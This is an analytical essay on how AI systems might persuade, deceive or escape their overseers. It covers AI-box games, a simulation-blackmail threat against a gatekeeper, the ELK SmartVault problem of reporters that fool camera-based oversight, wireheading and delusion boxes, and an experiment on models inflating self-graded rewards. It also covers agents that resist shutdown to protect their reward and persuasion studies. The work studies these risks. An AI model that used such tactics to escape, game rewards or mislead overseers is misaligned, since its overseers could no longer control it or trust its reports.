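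The reported AI-box games were far from a random sample. Yudkowsky said he would play only people who favoured boxing and said they couldn't imagine how an AI would persuade them. Later players volunteered, often after hearing that others had won, and nobody knows how many games went unreported. Suppose that AI players win 10 of every 100 games, but people write up 90 percent of the wins and 10 percent of the losses. Readers would then see nine wins and nine losses and conclude that the AI gets out half the time. Yudkowsky suggested that players announce each game publicly in advance, which would largely solve the reporting problem if everybody did it.

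Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and a commenter in the forum thread *the hardcore ai box experiment* defends the games by saying that nobody meant them as formal research. The games were a reply to people who thought an isolated AI posed hardly any risk, and one honest win is enough to refute somebody who says a win could never happen.

Outsiders can't tell whether a win was honest, however. Yudkowsky says he keeps the transcripts secret because people who read one would tell themselves they wouldn't have fallen for it. He may well be right, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking that the players kept to the rules. Another commenter in the same thread wonders whether the gatekeeper agreed to say he had lost so that people would take AI safety more seriously, or simply because Yudkowsky paid him. Yudkowsky says he didn't cheat or buy the result,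 and there is no particular reason to disbelieve him, but his word is the main evidence.

It is also unclear whether a real gatekeeper would hold out longer than a player. A commenter in *ai box role plays* argues that somebody trying not to destroy the world would hold out longer than somebody trying to win a game. The same discussion includes the opposite argument, that a player can ignore everything in the story, while a real gatekeeper might have good reason to open the box if a cure for a real disease depended on it. Both effects probably exist, and the games can't show which is larger.

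*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares the gatekeeper to a prison guard. It doubts that Yudkowsky could talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours, and notes that guards rarely release even very clever prisoners. A reader answers that guards risk severe punishment and that most prisoners have little to offer them. A boxed AI might offer much more. In the game, though, the AI player can simply declare that nobody will arrest the gatekeeper. The essay concludes that AI safety researchers are the wrong people to guard a box because they enjoy strange arguments and pride themselves on changing their minds. This seems sound, and it also means that results from such players may not apply to other people.

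### Hawking's cat

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, made the best-known argument against the persuasive AI in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published at Idle Words. He argues that Stephen Hawking, though far more intelligent than his cat, could not have talked an unwilling cat into its carrier, even if he had given up physics to study what motivates cats. Cegłowski expects complaints that he chose a disabled man, and replies that this is why the comparison works, since an AI would start out as a program on a server, with no body, and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. It might also be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. Boing Boing repeated the cat argument in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

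He extends the argument to an AI with a body. Einstein could have tried to force a cat into a carrier, but his intelligence would not have helped much. Even armies can fail against simpler creatures. In the 1930s, the Australian army sent trucks with machine guns to kill emus, but the birds scattered and the army failed.

The cat example is flawed because a cat doesn't understand English. Hawking could not give it a reason, true or false, whereas people give each other reasons all day and often act on them. Cegłowski himself describes being persuaded by a radio host, who could only talk. As a young man he used to drive home through the Vermont woods listening to the host's late-night show about conspiracies and flying saucers, and he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was "an incredibly persuadable person".

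Hawking could also get the cat into the carrier more easily, by asking somebody to do it. For more than thirty years, he spoke through a computer and got most physical things done by asking other people. He is a rather good example of how much a mind can do by talking alone, provided that other people want to help. His helpers were glad to do what he asked, so his example supports the point about Alice more than it supports the idea of overpowering a gatekeeper's will.

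Cegłowski doubts that a very different mind could understand us. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* imagines a human race of geniuses who notice the stars flickering in a pattern and work out a great deal about the senders from very little data. Because it is fiction, it can only illustrate the possibility. Today's language models don't have to infer so much from so little, since their developers trained them on an enormous amount of what people have written to and about each other, while people have no comparable body of writing by cats.

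What survives of the cat argument is that intelligence guarantees nothing. Some people will refuse whatever anyone tells them. But an AI with many users doesn't need to persuade any particular one of them. If each person had only a 1 percent chance of agreeing to some request, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one person in 500 would agree is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

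Real people's decisions are not independent, because people warn one another, and most requests would do little harm unless more than one person complied. Still, the calculation shows why a single stubborn gatekeeper is a poor guide to what happens when millions of people use a product.

Cegłowski also imagines visitors in strange robes who ask you to help prepare for the arrival of a UFO, and who answer every objection so well that after an hour you believe them. He recommends looking at the robes and the remote compound instead of the argument. A gatekeeper could similarly decide beforehand that no argument is a good reason to open the box. Finding one irresistible should then make her more suspicious. The drawback is that she would also turn down a good argument if the AI ever had one.

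### A threat to simulate the gatekeeper

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, devised a case in which the boxed AI uses the brain in a vat as a threat. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander retells it on his blog, Slate Star Codex. The AI tells its gatekeeper that it is running a million copies of her, detailed enough to be conscious, and that it will torture them unless she lets it out. She answers that she doesn't care about copies of herself. The AI replies that it made the copies five minutes ago, and that each is hearing this same message and believes she is the original. It then asks how sure the gatekeeper is that she is outside the box.

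The gatekeeper may already be a brain in a vat, with the AI as the controller. Unlike the machinery in Putnam's scenario, the AI tells its victim about the vat, because its threat works only if she takes it seriously.

Everything depends on how she reasons about the odds. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that the threat is real, meaning that the AI can make such copies and has done so. One way to proceed is to weigh the possible worlds first. There is a 0.1 percent chance that she is in a world with copies, and in that world nearly everyone who hears the message is a copy. With $p$ for the chance that the threat is real and $N$ for the number of copies,

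$$P(\text{copy}) = p \times \frac{N}{N+1} = 0.001 \times \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}001} \approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1 percent.

The other way is to count observers. Imagine a thousand AIs making this threat to a thousand gatekeepers, when only one of the AIs can carry it out. A thousand originals hear the message, and so do a million copies. If she might equally well be any of them, then

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{pN}{pN+1} = \frac{1000}{1001} \approx 0.999,$$

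or about 99.9 percent. Philosophers call the first approach the self-sampling assumption and the second the self-indication assumption.

If the thousand gatekeepers all existed, the two approaches would both give 99.9 percent. They differ because only one conversation is taking place, and the other 999 are possibilities. Someone who counts observers treats her own existence as evidence for a world with more people in it, while someone who weighs worlds first doesn't. Philosophers have argued about this for decades without settling it.

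The philosopher Adam Elga defended part of this reasoning in 2004, using a villain called Dr Evil who learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and so should surrender. But Dr Evil knows that the duplicate exists, while Armstrong's gatekeeper has only the AI's word that any duplicates exist. The choice between 0.1 and 99.9 percent arises from that uncertainty.

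Counting observers also lets the AI strengthen its threat by claiming to simulate more copies. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation* describes a version with a trillion simulated people, in which the AI promises endless euphoria to those who open the box and endless torment to those who don't. With a trillion copies, even a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real again gives the gatekeeper a 99.9 percent probability of being a copy. She can resist this if she finds bigger claims less believable. If she gives the threat one chance in a trillion, the probability falls to one half, and it falls further if her doubt grows faster than the number of copies. More copies would need more computing power, so some extra doubt seems reasonable, but it is hard to justify any particular amount.

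Her probability of being a copy doesn't settle what she should do, either. Let $T$ be how bad it would be for her to be tortured and $D$ how bad it would be to release the AI. If she considers only the effects of her own choice, she should open the box when

$$P(\text{copy}) \times T > \big(1 - P(\text{copy})\big) \times D.$$

If the gatekeeper thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that she is a copy, the torture would have to be about a thousand times worse than the release to justify letting the AI out. If she thinks the chance is 99.9 percent, the torture would only need to be a thousandth as bad. Most people would still consider a release that killed everyone more than a thousand times worse than one person's torture, so an unselfish gatekeeper could refuse even if she accepted that she was almost certainly a copy.

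Refusing would be easier if she had decided on it in advance. Vice suggests that a strict policy of ignoring such blackmail may be the only way to resist it. An AI that could copy her accurately would also know that she always refuses threats, so it would gain nothing by making one. She might also resolve to switch the machine off at the first threat of torture, which would be a sensible response to what the threat revealed about the AI.

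This reply has some gaps. It works only if the gatekeeper would really keep to her policy, since the AI could see through a bluff. It doesn't protect her from an AI that enjoys torturing people or has misjudged her. An AI might also commit itself to carrying out its threats whatever her policy is, and it is then unclear why her commitment should win over the AI's. Decision theorists disagree about who has the advantage.

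The gatekeeper can also doubt that the AI can do what it claims. A text conversation contains very little information about a brain, and no amount of intelligence can recover memories that left no trace in the conversation. She could ask the AI for her childhood telephone number, or for something else she has never typed or told anyone. An AI with a million accurate copies of her could look it up, and would have good reason to, since a correct answer would make its threat more believable. If it made excuses, she could reasonably conclude that it had no such copies. A correct answer would be much more frightening, though the AI might have found the number in an old record.

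If the AI could run accurate copies of the gatekeeper, it would hardly need the threat. It could try a different conversation on each of a million copies and use the one that worked best. This is a worse prospect for the gatekeeper than the original story and, unlike the threat, it doesn't require the copies to be conscious. If Godfrey-Smith is right to doubt that pure software can have experiences, anyone having experiences knows that she isn't one of the copies.

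Some readers of Slate Star Codex make a simpler objection. One writes that somebody could torture a billion simulations of him and he would never feel any pain. This is a fair answer to the AI's first threat, which depends on the gatekeeper caring about copies of herself. It doesn't answer the second, because a simulated copy of him would write the same comment and be wrong.

Nobody has reported an AI system that could carry out Armstrong's threat, and the case is best read as a puzzle about probability and blackmail. In a less exotic version with the roles reversed, human testers keep an AI unsure whether its world is real.

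### Language models as brains in vats

All these stories assume that the AI understands what it is talking about. The 2023 paper *Brain in a Vat* argued that the language models of its time did not, because they lacked what it called grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for.

*Brain in a Vat* illustrates the problem with two sessions of GPT-4 that were given the remark "It is hot today" and left to reply to each other. One session advised sunscreen and the other mentioned ice cream. Within a few turns they were thanking each other and wishing each other a nice day, which they kept doing in slightly different words. The paper compares this to a merry-go-round, in which symbols lead only to other symbols and never to the actual heat they describe.

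Putnam had imagined something very similar in 1981. He described machines that could hold a conversation but had no eyes or ears, and noted that two of them could fool each other forever even if the rest of the world vanished. He didn't think their talk of apples referred to apples.

The GPT-4 conversation is weak evidence for this, however. Two polite people with nothing to discuss also end up thanking each other, but they can end the conversation. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to give a helpful reply to every message, and that alone could explain a loop of thanks. It was also a single conversation, which the paper calls preliminary.

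Putnam's own view of language gives some support to the claim that a language model's words can refer to things. He admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but thought that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell. A language model learns from text that people wrote about trees they had seen, so a causal chain connects the trees to its output. Whether that chain is enough for reference is still in dispute. Unlike a model that can only talk, Putnam could have walked up to an elm and asked somebody what it was.

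The paper's picture of a mind confined to text is now mostly of historical interest. Even the exam results it reprints from OpenAI include a version of GPT-4 that accepted images. That version scored 163 on the math section of the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test, compared with 157 for the version without images, and the two did equally well on the bar exam. The gain was small, but the exams are mostly text. For the question of grounding, the scores matter less than the source of the images, because a photograph of an elm depends on the elm in a way that a sentence about elms need not.

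Tools also let a model get current information about the world and act in it. A model connected to a weather service can find out whether it is hot today, and if the service is connected to a thermometer, the answer depends on the actual weather. *Brain in a Vat* also argued that people learn what things are by acting on them and making mistakes. An agent that books a train for the wrong day, notices the mistake and corrects it does a little of this. It usually won't remember the lesson in its next conversation unless its developers store the result or use it in further training. All of this still reaches the model through an interface that somebody else controls, as the brain's experiences do. But the same is true of everything a person learns by telephone, and we usually accept that people on the telephone are talking about real things.

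A model's words could do harm even if they were poorly grounded. If a parrot squawks "fire" in a crowded theatre, people may get hurt on the stairs because they know what a fire is, even though the parrot doesn't. Similarly, a man who reads that he should stop taking his insulin knows which bottle the sentence is about, whether or not the chatbot that wrote it does. *Brain in a Vat* attributes much of the apparent intelligence of language models to people's habit of finding meaning in whatever they read, and the same habit would let meaningless text persuade them. Experiments are needed to find out whether such text does change people's minds, and by how much.

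Grounding affects whether we should call the result deception. Deception needs an aim, so it seems to require that the deceiver can represent that aim. A model whose words referred to nothing might be unable to deceive anyone, but it could still leave the man with a false belief about his insulin. It might do so more often than a model with better contact with the world, because it could not find out that the sentence was wrong.

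## Theories about people who see only what an AI shows them

An AI system could understand a situation well and still leave the people who rely on it with a false picture, even without telling them anything untrue. People often judge a system's work by what they can see of it, so a system that can affect what they see may win their approval without doing the work.

### The diamond in the SmartVault

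The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. It describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The building has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't operate it, so an AI does. The owner watches the diamond through a camera.

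The AI contains a predictor, which uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI runs the predictor on many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest. Nobody could watch all these videos, so the developers train another model to imitate people's ratings.

Rating each plan by its video lets the owner use plans he doesn't understand. He can't follow a thousand adjustments to doors and motors, but he can see whether the diamond appears on its pedestal at the end of the video. However, a plan that traps the thief may produce the same video as one that lets him take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens. Both plans then get the same rating, so the search doesn't favour the one that keeps the diamond.

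It is debatable whether the second plan counts as deception. The search was designed to find plans that get a good rating, not to fool the owner, but this plan gets its rating because he believes something false.

Unlike a brain in a vat, the owner can walk over to the vault and look, but he would learn of a theft only after it had happened. He wants to reject the bad plan before the AI carries it out. He could also install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think that is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every camera. They also dislike the prospect of people continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

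### Asking the AI what it knows

Christiano and colleagues propose questioning the AI instead, by adding a reporter, a further part of the model that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the predictor correctly predicts that a photograph will appear in front of the lens, its calculations must contain information about the photograph. The problem of training a reporter to answer according to the information in the predictor's calculations is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

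The obvious method is to train the reporter to answer correctly in cases so simple that people are sure what happened. This may not make it answer honestly in harder cases, because two very different reporters would do equally well in training.

A direct translator puts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. For example, if the predictor kept track of what is at every point in space, the translator would find the points where the diamond is and check whether they are in the vault or in a thief's bag. A human simulator instead answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

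| What happens | What the camera shows | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond stays | The diamond | No theft, so yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief takes it and tapes up a crooked photograph | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| Later: a thief takes it and leaves a perfect photograph | What looks like the diamond | No | No | Yes |

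Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the training cases, $y_i$ the label that a person gives case $x_i$, and $\ell$ the penalty for an answer that differs from the label. A reporter $R$ then has the average penalty

$$L(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(R(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

If people label every case correctly, the translator and the simulator both match every label, so they get the same penalty, and more cases of the same sort won't change that. If people make mistakes, training favours the simulator. For example, if they mislabel 10 cases out of 1,000, the simulator copies the mistakes and gets no penalty, while the translator is penalised for its correct answers in those 10 cases.

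The developers could stage some skilful thefts themselves, so that they know the right answer whatever the camera shows. This would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who knows about every trick the developers thought of. Such a reporter would still fail when the AI found a new trick.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later held a contest for solutions. *ELK prize results* describes one strategy that starts from two worlds with the same camera picture, but in one the diamond is safe and in the other somebody has stolen it. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, so one could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might earn that reward by making its answers depend on an irrelevant hidden fact, such as the temperature of a pipe.

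All of this assumes that the predictor's picture of the world contains something that corresponds to a diamond. *core assumptions of elk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the problem would be unsolvable otherwise, because there might be no natural difference between translating the predictor's thoughts and simulating a person's. The assumption seems reasonable for diamonds, but it is less obvious for questions such as whether a company is being run fairly.

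Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. The human simulator is one such way, but they don't claim that training would produce it. The SmartVault example is therefore a reason not to trust a method blindly, but it doesn't show how often real systems would fail in this way.

### Progress since 2021

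Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards solving the problem, or at least towards understanding why it is hard. The problem is still unsolved, but it is now clearer why it is hard.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, express the problem mathematically. They separate truthful answers, which match the world, from honest answers, which match what the AI believes. If $Y$ is the thing in question and $o$ is everything the AI observes, then the answer $y$ is honest when

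$$P_{AI}(Y = y \mid o) \ \ge\ P_{AI}(Y = y' \mid o)$$

for every other possible answer $y'$, where $P_{AI}$ is the probability according to the AI's own model of the world. Suppose the wind gauge at a weather station jams at zero and the AI doesn't know. If it reports a calm day during a gale, it is honest but wrong.

Friedl and colleagues show that for a capable enough AI with enough information, the honest answers are also the true ones, so rewarding true answers looks like a good way to encourage honesty. But they also prove that such rewards can teach an AI to say what the evaluator giving them would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a pattern that the AI can learn, every AI that does as well as possible in all circumstances will do this. The same may happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, provided the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation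 outside training.

The second result applies to any training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable AIs. It shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, but not how likely dishonesty is. Real training methods probably aren't indifferent, since they may find some solutions more easily than others, but nobody knows whether the translator or the simulator is easier to find. The proof doesn't rule out guaranteeing honesty with methods that look inside the AI. It also assumes that people and the AI divide the world into the same things, which makes the problem easier.

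Experiments have had some success with an easier version of the problem. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to know something, act on it and deny knowing it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Another language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. The techniques that worked best involved writing the first few words of the model's reply and letting it continue, which often got it to reveal what it would otherwise have denied. Cywiński and colleagues had planted the secrets themselves, so they could check whether the auditor was right, which the owner of the SmartVault cannot do.

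*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another approach, in which developers train the model with evaluators of varying quality and indicate each time how good the evaluator is. When they use the model, they ask for the answer it would give to an ideal evaluator. They hope it will draw on knowledge that weaker evaluators couldn't have tested. But no ideal evaluator took part in the training, so the method still depends on how the model generalises from weaker ones.

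The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now wants to understand why a model behaves as it does. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aimed to distinguish cases in which the model predicts that the diamond will really stay from cases in which it predicts that somebody will tamper with the camera. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the group's executive director, sets out a broader plan to find step-by-step explanations of what a neural network computes. If researchers knew why a model's answers were right in training, they could work out when those answers would stop being right, for instance because the model gives true answers only when it predicts that it is in training.

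This would require a huge advance. In the post's example, researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, solves a certain type of maths problem, but they can't work out the figure by analysing the network. ARC's executive director gives it about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, but still thinks the attempt is worthwhile. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still lists eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

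### An AI that deceives itself

An AI might also falsify what it sees itself. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a device called a delusion box, which sits between an agent and its surroundings. Whatever the surroundings send passes through the box before it reaches the agent, and the agent can program the box however it likes. In symbols,

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t),$$

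where $o^e_t$ is what the surroundings send at time $t$, $o_t$ is what the agent receives, and $d_t$ is the program it has chosen for the box. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. This is a brain in a vat that acts as its own controller.

Ring and Orseau ask what four idealised agents would do with the box. A reinforcement-learning agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Its reward arrives as part of its input, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward forever.

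They also estimate when it would do so. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that the agent gives probability $P$ to there being a delusion box, and that it expects an average reward $\bar r$ if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

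$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects a score of 0.5 for honest work will use the box once it is more than about 67 percent sure that the box exists. An agent that expects 0.9 may wait until it is about 91 percent sure.

A goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal as quickly as possible, but it recognises success only by what it observes, so it uses the box when that would produce the right observations sooner than achieving the goal. A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next input correctly, so it programs the box to show something dull and regular.

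The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. Its goal is to rule out as many theories about the world as it can, so it looks for inputs it can't predict. It would learn little from a box it programmed itself, and the box would block its view of everything else. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent won't use the box consistently.

They compare using the box to human drug use, but the comparison fits some of the agents better than others. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to change its reward, so it can still receive accurate information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which cuts them off from that information.

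An agent that had given itself maximum reward could still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also consider a reinforcement-learning agent whose program the outside world can alter. They argue that under reasonable conditions it would behave just like an agent that cares only about survival, because it gets full reward as long as its program stays intact. People who might switch it off would then be a threat to it. The knowledge-seeking agent might be no safer, since nothing in its goal would stop it from experimenting on people.

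These agents are mathematical ideals that no real computer could fully run, and Ring and Orseau argue for most of their conclusions rather than rigorously proving them. Still, they make a good point that if a designer defines an agent's success by its inputs, the agent can succeed by changing those inputs.

Researchers call this sort of behaviour wireheading, or producing the signal of success or pleasure directly, without bringing about what the signal is meant to indicate. The name refers to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food.

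One proposed remedy is to define success by the agent's model of the world. A mother who wants her son to get home safely wants more than a picture of him at home, and a picture she knew was forged wouldn't satisfy her. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this remedy, which the computer scientist Bill Hibbard worked out in 2012. The agent would need an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent without one has simpler problems. It might, for example, mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself. The designer must still identify which part of the agent's model represents the son, or the diamond, and this brings back the problem of the SmartVault.

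Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simple kind of wireheading in two small language models. They trained the models on arithmetic, on judging whether film reviews were positive, and on summarising news articles. In one version, each model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but an outside measure of quality set the reward.

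When Llama-3.1-8B set its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while the measured quality stayed at about 0.05. Quality reached about 0.20 when the rewards came from outside. The other model, Mistral-7B, also inflated its grades but still got about 75 percent of the arithmetic right.

On summaries, grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so only about 0.37 of the inflation seems to come from control of the reward. The experiment also made cheating very easy, because training rewarded a high number and the model only had to write one. It is good evidence that training can teach small models this behaviour, but it doesn't show that a large model would look for a way to control its reward if nobody had offered one.

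### Happiness by the shortest route

An AI whose goal concerns people's feelings might produce those feelings directly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that has the final goal of making us happy and puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains. It might meet that goal even better by copying our minds into a computer, recording a minute of bliss and repeating it forever. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI satisfies the words of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

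Bostrom's AI may understand very well that its programmers wouldn't want electrodes. But they gave it the goal of making people happy, as their code defined happiness, and not the goal of doing what they meant. Their intentions matter to the AI only so far as they help or hinder that goal, for example because the programmers might switch it off if they realized it was going to use electrodes. Greater intelligence therefore wouldn't solve the problem, although people sometimes take the story to be about a machine too stupid to know what "happy" means.

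It has become much less plausible since 2014 that an AI would fail to understand a goal, because much of the text that language models learn from is about what people want and what they would hate. A modern chatbot asked how to cheer up someone's grandmother will suggest visits and old photographs, and almost certainly not brain surgery. Critics can fairly say that Bostrom's example assumed programmers would have to write goals out by hand as formulas, whereas developers can now describe what they want in ordinary language to a system that understands it.

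An AI system's understanding of what people want gives developers something better to train it towards, but doesn't ensure that the training works. The system could use that understanding as a confidence trickster does, against the people it understands. *Returning to ARC* argues that current systems already take actions their developers didn't intend, to succeed at a task or appear to succeed. Developers can penalise the bad behaviour they find, but a model may learn only to avoid the penalties. ARC's executive director guesses that there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is superhuman in all areas. This guess shows that someone can accept that AI systems understand people and still worry about them.

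With language models, the problem is also less likely to involve electrodes. If people reward a chatbot for answers they like, they will rate a plan for compulsory brain surgery badly as soon as they read it. They may rate flattery well, and researchers can look for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in today's models.

A person with an electrode in his brain could still see the room around him, so electrodes alone wouldn't make him a brain in a vat. A vat becomes the easy solution when the AI's goal covers more of a person's experience. If an AI had to make people feel loved, busy and successful, a convincing simulation might be easier to arrange than a world in which they really were. If experiences are all that matters in life, it is hard to say what would be wrong with the simulation.

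### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give you any experience you chose, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While you floated in its tank, you would think it was really happening. Nozick expected that most people would refuse to plug in. If only pleasant experience mattered to them, they would have no reason to refuse, so he concluded that experiences are not all that matters.

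Robert Nozick suggested three reasons people would not want to spend their lives in a tank that simulates experiences. They want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone in the tank is brave or kind. And they want contact with something deeper than a world that other people have made.

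Nozick didn't test his claim that people would refuse to enter the machine, and later surveys complicate it. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54 percent wanted to leave, compared with 13 percent of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison and half of those told they were really rich artists in Monaco.

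The Monaco result is the most surprising, because those students could have had a life that was both real and luxurious. De Brigard attributes his results to status quo bias, a preference for keeping what one already has. On this view, many people refuse to enter Nozick's machine because they are attached to their present lives, whether or not those lives are real.

But the groups were small. If they were equal in size, each had 24 students, and 54, 13 and 50 percent correspond to 13, 3 and 12 people. The 54 percent figure then has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so we can't tell from the survey whether luxury made any difference, though the prison result is clearer.

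Someone may also have good reasons to stay in the machine. A student who learns that her whole life has been in it might not want to lose her friends, even if she isn't sure what they are, and she can want to keep them without caring only about pleasure. She can also value reality and still prefer a pleasant simulation to a prison cell, since that preference shows only that she would give up reality to avoid prison.

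Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven changed the machine instead of the starting point. About 29 percent of the people they asked said they would enter the usual machine, but 53 percent would take a pill that gave them similar experiences, and 89 percent would take a pill that improved their abilities. The tank and wires therefore seem to put some people off. The difference between the two pills suggests that many people also care about what they can actually do, which supports Nozick.

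Bostrom's electrodes are closer to a machine that Kelly Inglis asked people about, which would give everybody pure pleasure without any simulated world. Only 5.3 percent of respondents thought this would be a good future.

### Choosing a virtual world

A virtual world doesn't have to work like Nozick's machine. Suppose a retired teacher with bad knees spends most of her day in a virtual town with thousands of other people. She runs a choir, quarrels with a neighbour about a hedge and visits a friend whose wife has died. She knows the town is virtual, and she and the others are there by choice.

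Two of Nozick's objections have little force here. She really runs the choir, because the singers are real people who get better or worse depending on what she does, and she can be kind to her friend or fail to be. His remaining objection, that people in the machine are limited to a world other people have made, is true of the virtual town but also partly true of London. Anyone who agrees with Chalmers that virtual objects are real will think the hedge is worth quarrelling about. A world like this could be a good place to live, especially for people whose bodies or circumstances limit what they can do elsewhere.

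The teacher's consent makes a large difference, because she has no false belief about where she is. Nozick's customers also consent, but they then forget, so they agree in advance to being deceived. This is less bad than an AI putting someone in a vat while he is asleep, but for most of their time in the machine, the customers can't reconsider a choice they don't remember making.

Consent also depends on how the person came to give it. If an AI falsely tells the teacher that all her friends have moved to the town, or wears her down over months when she is lonely, her agreement counts for much less. Children who grow up in the town haven't consented at all.

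Being able to leave lets people correct a bad choice. In Nozick's thought experiment, customers leave the tank every two years to select their next experiences. The psychologist Joshua Greene imagines a company that wakes its customers every ten years, asks whether they want to continue, and then removes their memory of the interruption. These customers can choose each time, but they have very little information beyond the company's account of the outside world.

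A perfect vat could also fake the way out. A man might press a button marked "exit", wake up in a laboratory and go home to his family while the machine was still producing everything he experienced. He could no more trust the exit than the owner of the SmartVault could trust the camera. The teacher is safer if she takes off a headset every night and eats dinner with people who have never worn one.

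People may also have a working exit and not want to use it because life outside is worse. Most of De Brigard's imaginary prisoners chose to stay because of what was waiting for them outside. If people who entered a virtual world let their houses fall down and forgot how to run their farms and hospitals, they might reasonably refuse to leave. An AI that maintained the simulation would then have great power over them without deceiving or forcing anyone. To keep a real choice, they would need to maintain somewhere worth going back to, and some of them would need to be able to repair or shut down the machines.

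## Experiments on how chatbots influence people

A chatbot supplies only the words in one window, while a virtual town supplies everything its residents see and hear while they wear their headsets. Chatbot users can also close the window and call a friend. To measure how a chatbot's words influence people, researchers randomly assign them to talk to a chatbot or do something else, then compare the two groups' answers.

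### Changing political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models that the researchers had told to argue for the statement, and then rated it again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so a model's effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end.

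The average effect across everything tested was 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive when it chatted with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written.

Many people who worry about persuasive AI expect bigger models to be more persuasive, or expect a model to do much better once it knows whom it is talking to. Both helped, but not by much. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model went with a gain of about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information, such as the person's starting opinion, age and party, added about 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. (A chatbot that somebody has confided in every day for a year would know far more than that, and these experiments didn't include one.)

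What developers did to a model after its main training could matter more than its size. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were probably the same size, but the newer one moved people by 3.5 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models' instructions, testing several strategies from research on persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and drawing out their views before arguing. Giving people a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving them by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values and drawing people out did worse than having no strategy.

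Many of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate. The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81 percent as accurate. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted people's opinions by 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate.

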